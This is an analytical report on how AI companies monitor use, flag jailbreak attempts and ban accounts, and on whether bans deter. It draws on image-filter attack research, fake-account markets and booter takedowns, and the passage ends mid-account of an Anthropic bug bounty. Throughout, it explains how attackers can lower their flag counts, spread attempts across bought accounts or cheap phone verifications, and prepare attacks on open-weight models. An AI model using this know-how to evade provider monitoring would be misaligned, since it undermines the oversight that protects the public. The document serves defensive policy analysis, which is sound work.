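# Usage Monitoring and Account Bans as a Deterrent to Misuse of Frontier AI

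## How AI companies monitor use, and how a ban might deter

Companies that offer advanced AI models over the internet monitor how people use them. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, run automated systems that look for signs of misuse, have staff review what those systems flag, and close the accounts of users who break their rules. They monitor use because a model that can help a student understand an infectious disease can also help someone spread one, and because training alone does not make a model refuse every harmful request.

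Closing an account stops whoever was using it, at least on that account. The threat of a ban may also deter other misuse. People mostly get past a model's safeguards by trial and error, which takes more money and effort if each failed attempt puts an account at risk. Some attackers may then give up, and others may never start. Monitoring would therefore prevent some attacks in addition to those it catches. But this deterrent would disappear if getting a new account took almost no money or effort.

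A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker does not need a new one for each request. Monitoring applies only to models that run on a provider's own servers. Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own hardware, where the developer sees none of the requests and has no account to close.

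### One request, from refusal to ban

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help growing a dangerous pathogen. They also use *safety classifiers*, separate AI systems that judge requests or answers and block the harmful ones. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and runs several at once, each looking for one type of harm, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When a request looks suspicious, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model towards a harmless answer. It stops the answer altogether only in a narrow set of cases. OpenAI can hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and the user sees none of the answer if it fails them.

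Whether or not the system blocks the request, it can leave a *flag*, a record that it classified the request or the session as suspicious. A single flag usually has little effect on the user. OpenAI typically responds to problematic content in ChatGPT with a warning or a blocked answer, and reserves bans for egregious behavior. Repeated flags can have larger effects. In June 2026, OpenAI explained that an account that sent many risky requests about biology or cybersecurity could face extra checks on every request it sent to certain GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject, and that new risky activity could prolong those checks.

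Later review depends on *data retention*, the provider's storage of customers' requests and the model's answers for a set period. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API, the interface through which businesses build a model into their own products, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven years, according to *How long do you store my data?*. The same periods apply to Anthropic's business products.

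Some business customers have an arrangement under which the provider stores none of their data. The older safety systems compatible with this arrangement evaluate each interaction alone. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that repeated probing of safeguards, or coordination between accounts, may be detectable only by examining many interactions together. OpenAI uses an automated system that searches for such patterns in encrypted or customer-held data and gives its staff a category and a severity, but not the text. Other providers have instead made storage a condition of access, as Anthropic did by requiring 30 days of storage for Claude Fable 5.

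Stored data let companies judge use more slowly, and with more information, than a classifier can in the moment. OpenAI's trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, then dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries, which can reveal misuse that looks harmless one message at a time. Both companies also use *cross-account monitoring*, which links related requests over time and between accounts.

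If the reviewers find a violation, the company often warns the user first. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safeguards as a ground for a warning, so even a failed jailbreak can count against a user. A temporary suspension or permanent closure may follow, though serious violations can lead to closure without repeated warnings. The user can appeal. Anthropic also issues warnings, bans accounts for repeated violations and hears appeals.

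Enforcement is more complicated for business customers, because the person typing may be one of the customer's own users. If an organization's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. Developers can avoid this by attaching a stable identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI block one person without blocking the rest. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a milder sanction for its specialist cyber models, a temporary loss of access that ends after seven days.

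Few cases reach the police. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Separately, the law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sends these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes them to law enforcement. Someone who tries and fails to jailbreak a model on another subject would ordinarily face nothing worse than losing the account.

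Bans have become common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, compared with the 690,000 that Anthropic reported for the same months of 2025. The 2026 total includes breaches of the terms of service and accounts from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Because it does not separately count people who tried to get past a safeguard, the sixteenfold rise does not show that Anthropic caught sixteen times as many attackers.

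### Why the search leaves a trail

An attacker cannot see inside the classifier. They receive either an answer or a short notice, such as OpenAI's "This content can't be shown", without any indication of which part of the request caused the block or how close the request came to passing. So they have to work by trial and error.

An attacker can fail many times before succeeding. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, and each attempt is independent, an attacker can expect about 199 failures before the first success. A classifier that flags nine failures in ten would flag about 179 of them. These figures are invented, and a skilled attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts. But a classifier that lets an occasional jailbreak through may still flag most of the failed attempts that led to it.

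A successful jailbreak attempt may leave no flag, because the classifier did not recognize it, and only a later review of stored data is likely to find it. To prevent misuse, a ban therefore has to come while the user is still searching for a jailbreak. This matters most with universal jailbreaks, because one long search can enable many harmful requests, and if the finder shares the method, other people can use it without having risked their own accounts in a search.

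Innocent users also accumulate flags. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users whose legitimate requests are blocked to narrow them and try again. A system that only counts flags cannot easily distinguish a biologist who follows this advice several times in an afternoon from someone probing the safeguards.

### Four effects of a ban

Companies and commentators often say that bans "stop" misuse, which can mean several things. Strictly, *deterrence* means that a would-be attacker gives up, or never starts, because of the consequences they expect. It is very hard to observe, since someone who never makes an attempt leaves nothing in the provider's logs.

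Removal is easier to see than deterrence. When the provider finds an active attacker and closes the account, the activity on that account ends. Criminologists call the equivalent effect of prison incapacitation, and they have had trouble separating it from deterrence. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research on crime, Daniel Nagin faults the early studies of imprisonment for mixing up the crimes that the threat of prison discouraged with those that prisoners could not commit while locked up. Ban totals can be misread in the same way. They count removals, and they overstate even those, because closing an account does not confine the person who used it as prison would.

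Bans can also slow an attacker who is neither deterred nor permanently removed. Someone who needs a new account after every few dozen attempts will take longer to find a jailbreak, and the provider may use that time to fix the weakness. This delay may be all that a ban achieves against a patient attacker with money, but it is still useful provided someone at the company reviews the flagged activity.

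The last effect, *displacement*, reduces the benefit of the other three. It occurs when a blocked attacker carries on with a new account, a rival company's model, or an open-weight model. OpenAI tells developers that its blocks on individual users work only if the developers keep those users from opening new accounts, and the company's own bans can extend to other accounts of the same user. Neither measure stops a user from switching to a competitor's service. If a provider's flags fall after a wave of bans, the bans may have deterred attackers or sent them elsewhere, and the provider's own records will look much the same in both cases. Displacement may still reduce harm if the alternative is a weaker model, but a company cannot count the whole drop in flags as harm prevented.

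### Certainty, speed and severity

Theories of deterrence go back to the eighteenth-century reformers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, and they hold that a punishment's deterrent effect depends on its certainty, speed and severity. Nagin concludes that certainty matters most, specifically the certainty of being caught. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US Justice Department summary, states this finding even more strongly, but it draws on Nagin's work and so does not independently confirm it.

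The certainty of an account ban is the product of several probabilities. The classifier has to flag the attempt, the provider has to connect that flag with others or send it to a reviewer, and the reviewer has to decide on a ban. If those chances were 90, 50 and 50 percent, a single attempt would lead to a ban about 22 percent of the time. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one ban would exceed 90 percent, as long as the provider could tell that the same person made all ten. Trial and error therefore raises a user's risk of a ban, though spreading the attempts over many accounts makes them harder to link.

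Bans also deter attackers only if they know about the risk, because people respond to the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real one. NIJ makes this point about the police, who deter crime by strengthening offenders' belief that they will be arrested. Monitoring can catch attackers who are unaware of it, but it cannot deter them. A warning email makes them aware of the risk, but it also reveals that the provider has noticed them.

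The evidence on speed is thinner. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, studied speeding tickets from automatic cameras in a Czech town. Some tickets went out within days and others up to three months late, partly because of an administrative backlog and partly because the researchers randomized the order of processing. Receiving a ticket cut the likelihood of speeding by 34 to 44 percent. Delay had no detectable effect on the size of this reduction, contrary to the predictions of the crime scholars they surveyed. Prompt tickets only made the reduction start sooner. Drivers with a registered car and a modest fine are very different from determined attackers, but the benefit of acting sooner probably carries over. A fast ban may frighten people no more than a slow one, but it still leaves an attacker fewer days to keep trying.

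Bans differ from criminal punishment most sharply in severity. The studies behind the finding that certainty of punishment matters more than severity mostly concern punishments that were already heavy, such as long prison sentences made longer, so they don't show that providers can improve detection and ignore how much a ban hurts. Nagin also discusses an experiment in which the threat of even a short spell in jail led people to pay overdue court fines, and he concludes that certainty deters only when the consequence is unpleasant enough. He adds that arrest brings its own harms, including the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of standing, which a person who loses an account under a false name does not suffer.

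The severity of a ban therefore depends mostly on how much money and time it takes to get another working account. Opening a Claude account requires a phone number, according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, but verification by text message is not much of an obstacle. An *identity check*, which businesses also call know-your-customer (KYC), requires proof of who a customer is before granting access. This makes a banned account much harder to replace, because a person has only one real identity. Anthropic has begun to ask for a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, but only for a few use cases, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. *Cyber Safety* describes an OpenAI program that lets users verify their identity to gain access for high-risk security work. Most ordinary accounts require less proof than this, and at that level a somewhat harsher ban could make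 a real difference.

The *flagged-query cost* combines certainty and severity. It is what one flagged request costs the attacker, mainly its share of a lost account. If a provider closes an account after ten flags and a replacement costs $20, each flag costs about $2. That might be enough to deter someone who is just curious, but it would do little to deter a criminal group that expects to earn thousands. Whether monitoring deters misuse therefore depends as much on what the attacker expects to gain as on how closely the provider watches.

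## What a flagged query costs: the case of image filters

Researchers first worked out how much a flag hurts an attacker by studying image filters, not language models. Social networks use a classifier to check uploaded pictures for nudity and other banned material. Someone who wants to post a banned picture can alter it slightly so that it looks the same to people but the classifier no longer flags it. As with jailbreaks, finding a version that passes usually takes many attempts, and each attempt is a *query*.

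For years, researchers ranked attacks on image filters by the total number of queries they needed. The earliest attack that relied only on the filter's verdicts took more than 100,000 queries to work reliably, and later ones cut that by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that the total is the wrong measure when a platform punishes bad uploads. An attacker can upload a thousand harmless photos with almost no consequence, but may lose the account after uploading a handful that the filter recognizes as pornography.

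### The formula

They proposed to price an attack like this:

cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the number of all queries, including flagged ones, and c_0 is the small base cost of any query, such as bandwidth or the delays a platform imposes on very heavy users. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the filter labels as bad. The flagged-query cost, c_flagged, is added to c_0 for each of those. If c_flagged is zero, the formula gives the old count of total queries. Debenedetti and colleagues often set c_0 to zero instead, so that only flagged queries counted.

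Only the filter's output determines whether a query counts as flagged. A puppy photo that the filter wrongly flags as nudity counts, while a pornographic picture that it misses does not. The filter blocks whatever it flags, so the attacker learns at once whether each query was flagged. A provider of AI models can flag a request and still answer it, and attackers who cannot see which requests were flagged will probably find it harder to keep the number of flags low.

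Existing attacks did badly by this measure. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five of them against a standard image-recognition model, treating each picture's correct label as the one to evade. The model flagged between 50 and 84 percent of the queries. The attack that used the fewest queries needed only 328, but 244 of them were flagged.

The researchers then modified the attacks to make fewer flagged queries, and cut the number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest cut, from 4,975 flagged queries to 686, is a smaller advance than that factor suggests, because another attack already needed only 953.

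The modified attacks varied widely in how many extra queries they needed to avoid flags. One made less than half as many flagged queries as the original but two to three times as many unflagged ones. Others needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. In the most lopsided case, the attacker avoided about 340 flags by making roughly 1.1 million more unflagged queries. By the formula, that trade is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one.

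### Twenty-five accounts or twelve

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested the original and modified versions of one attack on a commercial nudity filter, using 200 pictures. The original attack typically needed 225 queries per picture, of which the filter flagged 172. The modified attack needed 311 queries, of which the filter flagged 79. The alterations were noticeable but did not change what the pictures showed. The modified attack made 86 more queries but drew 93 fewer flags, so it would be better for the attacker even if a flag were no worse than having to make one more query.

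To estimate how many accounts each attack would use up, the researchers borrowed a rule from Facebook, which blocks an account from posting for a day after seven violations. At seven flags per account, the original attack's 172 flags would use up about 25 accounts, and the modified attack's 79 flags would use up 12. If a replacement account cost $20 (an invented price), the original attack would cost $500 in accounts and the modified one $240.

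An attacker would lose that many accounts to get a single picture through, and would lose as many again for each additional picture. A universal jailbreak takes only one search, so losing the same number of accounts would be a weaker deterrent to someone looking for one.

No one lost an account in this experiment. The company that sells the filter expects its customers to submit nudity and does not penalize them for it, so the figures of 25 and 12 combine one company's filter with another company's rules. Those rules are also milder than a ban. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, which still contains the seven-strike rule, a first strike usually brings only a warning. Seven strikes bring a one-day restriction, which rises to three days at eight strikes, seven days at nine and 30 days at ten. An attacker with 25 restricted accounts could use most of them again the next day, though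 with less room for further mistakes.

Other violations carry much heavier penalties. Meta's *Disabling accounts* says that the company may remove an account after five strikes, depending on how severe and frequent the violations are, and that content such as child sexual exploitation can get an account removed at the first offense. If Meta removed every account at five strikes, the same attacks would use up 35 and 16 accounts, respectively. The formula's single c_flagged is best read as an average of these penalties, since the actual penalty for a flag depends on what the picture shows and how many strikes the account already has.

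The calculation also assumes that the platform doesn't link a new account to the user's earlier ones. Meta disables accounts that people create to get around its restrictions, so someone on their twelfth account may lose it before using up its seven strikes. Debenedetti and colleagues considered only the simplest kind of monitoring, which counts a user's flags and bans the user when there are too many. They left out defenses that look for suspicious patterns across a series of queries, although other researchers had already built some. Against better monitoring, an attack could require more accounts than they calculated.

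### A thousand to one

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They called this an educated guess because platforms reveal little about their filters. They noted that Facebook let users upload 1,000 photos to an album and that Twitter, now X, allowed 2,400 posts a day. Twitter said only that it suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they took to mean five to ten, by analogy with Facebook. They also assumed that new accounts were the attacker's main expense and that an attack would take no more than a few days.

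The lower end of the range fits these numbers better than the upper end. Over four days, a Twitter user could make 9,600 posts, or roughly 1,000 to 1,900 for each violation that the account could survive. Reaching 10,000 posts per violation would take at least three weeks of posting at the daily limit, which is probably too long for an attack that lasts a few days.

The estimate is also out of date. X has cut the allowance for accounts without a paid checkmark from 2,400 posts a day to 50 original posts and 200 replies, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*. X's help page lists the new limit but still mentions the old one further down. Under the same assumptions, and counting replies, the ratio for an unpaid account drops to between 100 and 200. At that ratio, the million-query trade would waste money, but the modified attack on the nudity filter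 would still be worthwhile.

X reduced the number of ordinary queries each account can make without reducing the penalty for flagged ones. This hurts an attacker who avoids flags by sending huge numbers of harmless-looking uploads. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) had already objected that earlier work treated unflagged queries as if they were free. In their example, also set on X, an attacker makes 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. If the platform suspends an account after ten violations, the attacker loses ten accounts to flags. If the attacker opens a new account every time they reach the old limit of 2,400 posts a day, the unflagged queries require about 400 accounts. Under the new limit, again counting replies, they would require 4,000.

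Salmani and colleagues therefore designed attacks for any ratio between the two costs. They tested flagged queries that cost from 2 to 100,000 times as much as unflagged ones, as well as the case in which only flags count. Their changes helped only a little at ratios of 2 and 5, but the gains were large at 100 and 1,000. In some settings, an attacker with the same budget could get a picture past the classifier with an alteration up to 40 percent smaller. Their attacks also beat the strongest 2023 attack in the case where only flags counted.

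Attackers partly control how many flags they trigger, and the number falls as their methods improve, which is discouraging for a platform that relies on bans. A harsher penalty for each flag gives attackers more reason to switch to methods that trigger fewer, so their costs will tend to rise by less than the penalty does. A limit on total use makes switching less attractive, but it also restricts innocent users.

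### Flags before success

Debenedetti and colleagues ended by suggesting that people who build filters judge a defense by the number of flagged queries an attacker makes before succeeding. Tests usually measure how often an attack gets through. Such a test could give the same score to a filter that fails after five flags and one that fails after 500, but under a seven-flag rule, an attacker would need only one account to get past the first and about 72 to get past the second.

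The measure means little without a count of innocent uploads wrongly flagged, because a filter that flagged every picture would score very well on it. It also depends on the particular attack as well as the filter, and Salmani and colleagues show that a better attack can lower the number without any change to the filter.

Most tests of language models still count every query equally. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) criticized the standard practice of reporting how often a jailbreak succeeds within a fixed number of queries. Under that practice, a model jailbroken on the first query and one jailbroken on the tenth can both have a 100 percent failure rate. They argued that defenders should aim to make attacks take enough effort to deter realistic attackers, which is close to the reasoning behind account bans. But they measured that effort in computation. On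 one mid-sized model, the computation needed to succeed on half of the harmful requests varied more than 17-fold among their three attacks. Their measure has no term for a flag or a lost account, so an attack that needs little computation is rated as easy even if it would get its user banned within minutes.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) replied that measuring computation hides how much an attacker exposes themselves to the provider. It preferred to count calls to the target model, partly because repeated harmful queries can lead to warnings, restrictions or suspension. In its tests, the number of calls allowed per request changed which attack did better. With five calls, one attack had a success rate of 60.5 percent and another 43.5 percent, but with 100 calls the first reached 91.5 percent and the second 96 percent. Counting calls comes closer to measuring what a ban punishes,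 but it still treats flagged and unflagged calls the same.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that attacks can also involve different amounts of effort even when they use the same number of attempts. In one of their comparisons, an attack that had led another by 32 percentage points trailed it by 50 after they changed the number and arrangement of the attempts. Working out how many accounts an attack would use up requires knowing how many attempts a provider would have flagged, which neither count included.

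Debenedetti and colleagues concede that even a good count of flags would miss some of an attacker's work, because developing an attack on another system produces no flags on the target. They think such attacks succeed less often because they are not fitted to the target. An attacker could improve the odds by training a substitute model on the target's answers, but this requires submitting bad examples to the target, which produces flags.

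Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this kind of preparation on language models. They developed attacks on a small open-weight model and then used them against a larger one, which stood in for a model that attackers can reach only through its provider. The attacks worked on 15 percent of the harmful requests, and the success rate soon levelled off, so more computation was unlikely to raise it much. A provider's classifiers could still have flagged the failed attempts on the larger model, but not the earlier search on the small one.

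## Fake-account markets and takedowns of attack services

Merchants sell fake social-media accounts in bulk, so the price of replacing a banned account can be looked up. Researchers have also measured the effects of Twitter disabling most of the merchants' stock, and of police closing websites that sell attacks on other people's internet connections. In both cases, the crackdown worked at first, but its effects wore off within weeks or months.

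### Four cents an account

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. They placed 144 orders, usually for about 1,000 accounts each. Krebs on Security (2013) reported that the accounts cost a little over $5,000 in total.

The median price was four cents an account, and prices ranged from one cent to 20. Individual merchants rarely raised their prices, and never by more than three cents. They delivered 70 percent of orders within a day and 90 percent within three days. At four cents an account, the original attack on the nudity filter would use up 25 accounts costing $1, and the modified attack would use up 12 costing 48 cents. If a platform closed an account after ten flags, each flag would cost the attacker less than half a cent.

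Prices stayed low partly because Twitter mostly waited for an account to send spam before suspending it. Merchants kept accounts in stock for a median of 31 days with little risk of suspension. Twitter eventually suspended only 8 percent of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused.

A bought account was less reliable than a new one. After the sale, the seller or someone else logged back in to 10 percent of the accounts, and merchants resold 6 percent to other customers. Someone using such an account to probe an AI model's safeguards could lose it because of how a stranger used it.

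### What happened when Twitter disabled the stock

Thomas and colleagues identified registration patterns shared by the bought accounts and found several million matches in a year of Twitter sign-ups. Twitter then disabled an estimated 95 percent of the fake accounts that the 27 merchants had registered, including many not yet sold. The owners of only 0.08 percent of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93 percent of those requests fraudulent. This suggests that Twitter suspended very few genuine users, although some may never have appealed.

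The researchers immediately ordered another 14,067 accounts from the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks. Twitter had suspended 90 percent of them by the time they arrived. When the researchers asked for replacements, one merchant answered that "all of the stock got suspended", and another posted a notice that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, the researchers bought 6,879 more, and 54 percent of those arrived suspended.

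Thomas and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in the advertised price, but buyers care about the price of an account that works. If an account costs four cents and one in ten works, each working account costs 40 cents. If 46 percent work, each costs about nine cents. By this rough calculation, Twitter raised the price of a working account tenfold, and two weeks later it was still about double. Some merchants promised to replace faulty accounts within 48 hours, so they may have borne part of the loss. Even at its peak, the price was low enough to matter only to someone who needed thousands of accounts, and other buyers would mainly have noticed the delay.

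Checks at registration had a more lasting effect on prices, because they add to the cost of every account a merchant creates. Twitter accounts averaged $47 per thousand with a confirmed email address, compared with $30 without one. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts at about 10 cents each without phone verification and between 45 cents and $1.50 with it. The researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they could not check whether the Facebook offers were genuine.

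### The price of a phone check

Most platforms now text a verification code to a new user's phone, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive those codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which uses vendors' own listings to track the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the price covers only the verification, so it excludes any other cost of setting up an account.

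Prices vary widely between countries. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and to laws that require photo ID to buy one.

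Those laws do little for a platform that accepts phone numbers from anywhere, because a buyer can choose a number from a cheaper country. This probably explains much of the price difference between platforms. Verifications averaged 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 12 cents for Amazon, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp users can see an account's phone number, so someone who wants to pass for a local has to pay for a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in one country can post about another country's politics without most readers noticing.

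Price changes before elections are consistent with this explanation. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices in the country holding the election rose an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, as one would expect if buyers there can use foreign numbers.

The listed price can also understate the real cost, because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. If a vendor charges for failures, a 21 percent success rate makes each working verification cost almost five times the listed price. Platforms now recognize and block many cheap virtual numbers, but numbers from ordinary SIM cards are harder to distinguish from those of real customers.

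Passing a phone check does not seem to have become more expensive. In 2013, Thomas and colleagues saw vendors advertising phone verifications for 10 to 25 cents each, depending on order size. Twelve years later, COTSI's prices for the big social networks were 10 cents or less, even before adjusting for inflation, though the comparison is crude.

Governments have begun to act against the suppliers. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards behind many of these services. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers but kept selling verifications with numbers from other countries. In October 2025, police arrested seven people and seized equipment holding 40,000 active SIM cards in an operation announced by Europol (The Hacker News, 2025). A daily price index should make it easier to see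 whether such actions raise account prices.

AI accounts are part of this market, and COTSI lists OpenAI among the platforms it tracks. But OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says the company no longer requires a phone check to open an account or use ChatGPT, only to create a first API key. Anthropic requires a phone number for Claude, which would add 10 to 26 cents to the cost of replacing an account at average US and British prices.

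### Closing the sellers of attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called *booters* sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, to customers who need almost no technical skill. Some customers are teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam at school or disconnect an opponent from an online game.

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues examined whether police action reduced the number of attacks. They had five years of records from decoy computers that attackers had unknowingly used, and the running totals that many booters publish to attract customers. They modeled weekly attacks between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for the upward trend, the season and school holidays, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number. The coefficient for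 an FBI operation in December 2018 was −0.393, which multiplies the expected count by e^−0.393, or about 0.675, so there were about 32 percent fewer attacks than the model would otherwise have predicted.

They found five such falls and matched each to an event:

| Event | Date | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hacking site HackForums closes its booter market | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
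| A court sentences a man over the booter vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Looking for falls in attacks first, and then for events that might explain them, makes it easy to credit the wrong event. The largest fall followed a sentencing, but Collier and colleagues doubt that the sentence caused all of it, because other things were disrupting the market at the time. The fall also ranged from 47 percent in Poland to nothing detectable in France or Russia. Other sentences, including 24 months for a British teenager who ran a booter, produced no detectable fall. The researchers concluded that publicity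 about court cases had no consistent effect.

Seizures reduced attacks for longer when they closed several booters at once. Webstresser was the largest booter when police closed it, but attacks did not fall until two weeks later and stayed down for only three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation. The FBI's operation immediately took seven booters offline, including two of the three largest. Some customers moved to the largest remaining booter, which ended up with about 60 percent of the market, but total attacks stayed down for ten weeks.

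After a phone call from an FBI agent, the owner of HackForums closed the section where people found and compared booters. The 13-week fall that followed suggests that making a service hard to find can work as well as seizing it. However, police in several countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter users that December, in the middle of those 13 weeks, so the closure may not explain the whole fall.

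From March 2019, booters' own attack totals kept growing while the decoys recorded little growth, which also suggests displacement. The researchers think booters were switching to a kind of attack that does not pass through the decoys.

### Warnings

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried a much cheaper approach. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets, which had been rising throughout 2017, stopped rising during the campaign, while attacks on US targets rose slightly faster than before. Attacks on British targets began to rise again a few months after the advertisements ended.

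This compares two countries during one campaign, so something else in Britain could have caused the difference. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed short-term results from later campaigns in other European countries. But the British campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, so even a modest effect would have been good value.

Many booter customers believed that what they were doing was harmless and more or less legal, and the advertisements corrected them. Collier and colleagues do not think the advertisements worked by making people more afraid of punishment. The campaign seems to have kept new customers out of the market more than it changed existing customers' behavior.

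### The larger crackdown of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and police in the United States and Britain arrested seven people. A second wave in May 2023 took 13 more domains. Vu and colleagues tracked the aftermath by counting visits to the seized sites and combining four sources of data on attacks.

After the first wave of seizures, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. The new sites had 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones, so the seizures damaged those businesses. Total attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent but recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often drop around Christmas anyway, so the researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

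The second wave had no clear effect on attacks. It closed 11 booters, nine of which had already returned after the first wave. All 11 came back, half of them within two days. The median time between registering a new domain and getting a site running on it fell from eight hours to two. The first wave had driven out many of the less committed operators, and those who remained seem to have been better prepared.

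The NCA also set up fake booters, which recorded who signed up and then showed them a warning. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post by Cambridge researchers, says the larger aim was to make customers worry that any new booter might belong to the police. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, mostly in a short burst. On HackForums, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest than a similar study had five years earlier, though few posts expressed it. Police seized another 27 booters in December 2024, after the period covered by the study's attack data.

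The 2022 seizures covered more than three times as many domains as the FBI's 2018 seizures, but attacks stayed down for six weeks instead of ten. The two studies used different models, so the difference in duration may not be exact, but there is no sign that the larger operation reduced attacks for longer.

### What carries over to AI accounts

The Twitter study is the closest parallel to AI account bans. As in that study, an AI company could buy accounts from merchants, learn to recognize the merchants' other accounts, and close them before anyone uses them. This would slow the search for a jailbreak. The company would have to keep doing it, because the merchants in the study began to recover within two weeks.

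A shortage of accounts matters less to someone who has already found a universal jailbreak than it does to spammers. Spammers constantly need new accounts because a suspended account earns them nothing, but this attacker may need only one more. Even at the peak price of 40 cents, losing 100 accounts while searching for the jailbreak would have cost $40, a trivial sum to anyone with a serious purpose. Losing the jailbreak would be a bigger setback, because if the company noticed it and fixed the weakness, the attacker would have to start searching again.

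AI accounts may also cost more than Twitter accounts did, since access to the strongest models often requires payment details. The best evidence that a payment requirement matters comes from PayPal, which closed accounts linked to booters. At vDOS, only 11 percent of the customers who paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. Many casual customers evidently gave up when paying became inconvenient. But vDOS probably remained profitable, and PayPal had cut off the seller, whereas an AI company would be trying to recognize a banned buyer. A payment requirement also does nothing where a free account is enough, and it has less effect where merchants resell AI accounts with paid access.

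Booter customers are a poor guide to how determined attackers would behave. Most seem to have been young and unskilled, and only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address. Attacks recovered within weeks or months even though people like this are easy to deter. The takedown results probably apply best to people who try jailbreaks out of curiosity or to show off.

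Warnings may work on the same people. An AI company can warn anyone who triggers a flag, while the NCA had to guess people's intentions from their searches. But the NCA's advertisements seem to have worked because they told people something they did not know. Someone who looks for a way around a model's refusal to help with a weapon already knows that the company forbids it.

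## Safeguard tests without bans, and a proposal for counting bans

To estimate how much bans would cost an attacker, we need to know the price of a replacement account and how many accounts the attacker would lose while looking for a jailbreak. AI companies, governments and nonprofits already pay skilled people to look for jailbreaks, so their tests should be the best source for the second number. But testers often use accounts that won't be banned, and the best-known results are reported in hours or dollars, without the number of times monitoring flagged the testers. In 2025, safety researchers proposed a kind of test that would include the cost of bans.

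### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first large public test of its classifiers was a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company invited 405 people, some of whom had experience on a *red team*, a group engaged to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic asked them to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while prototype classifiers screened the conversation. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

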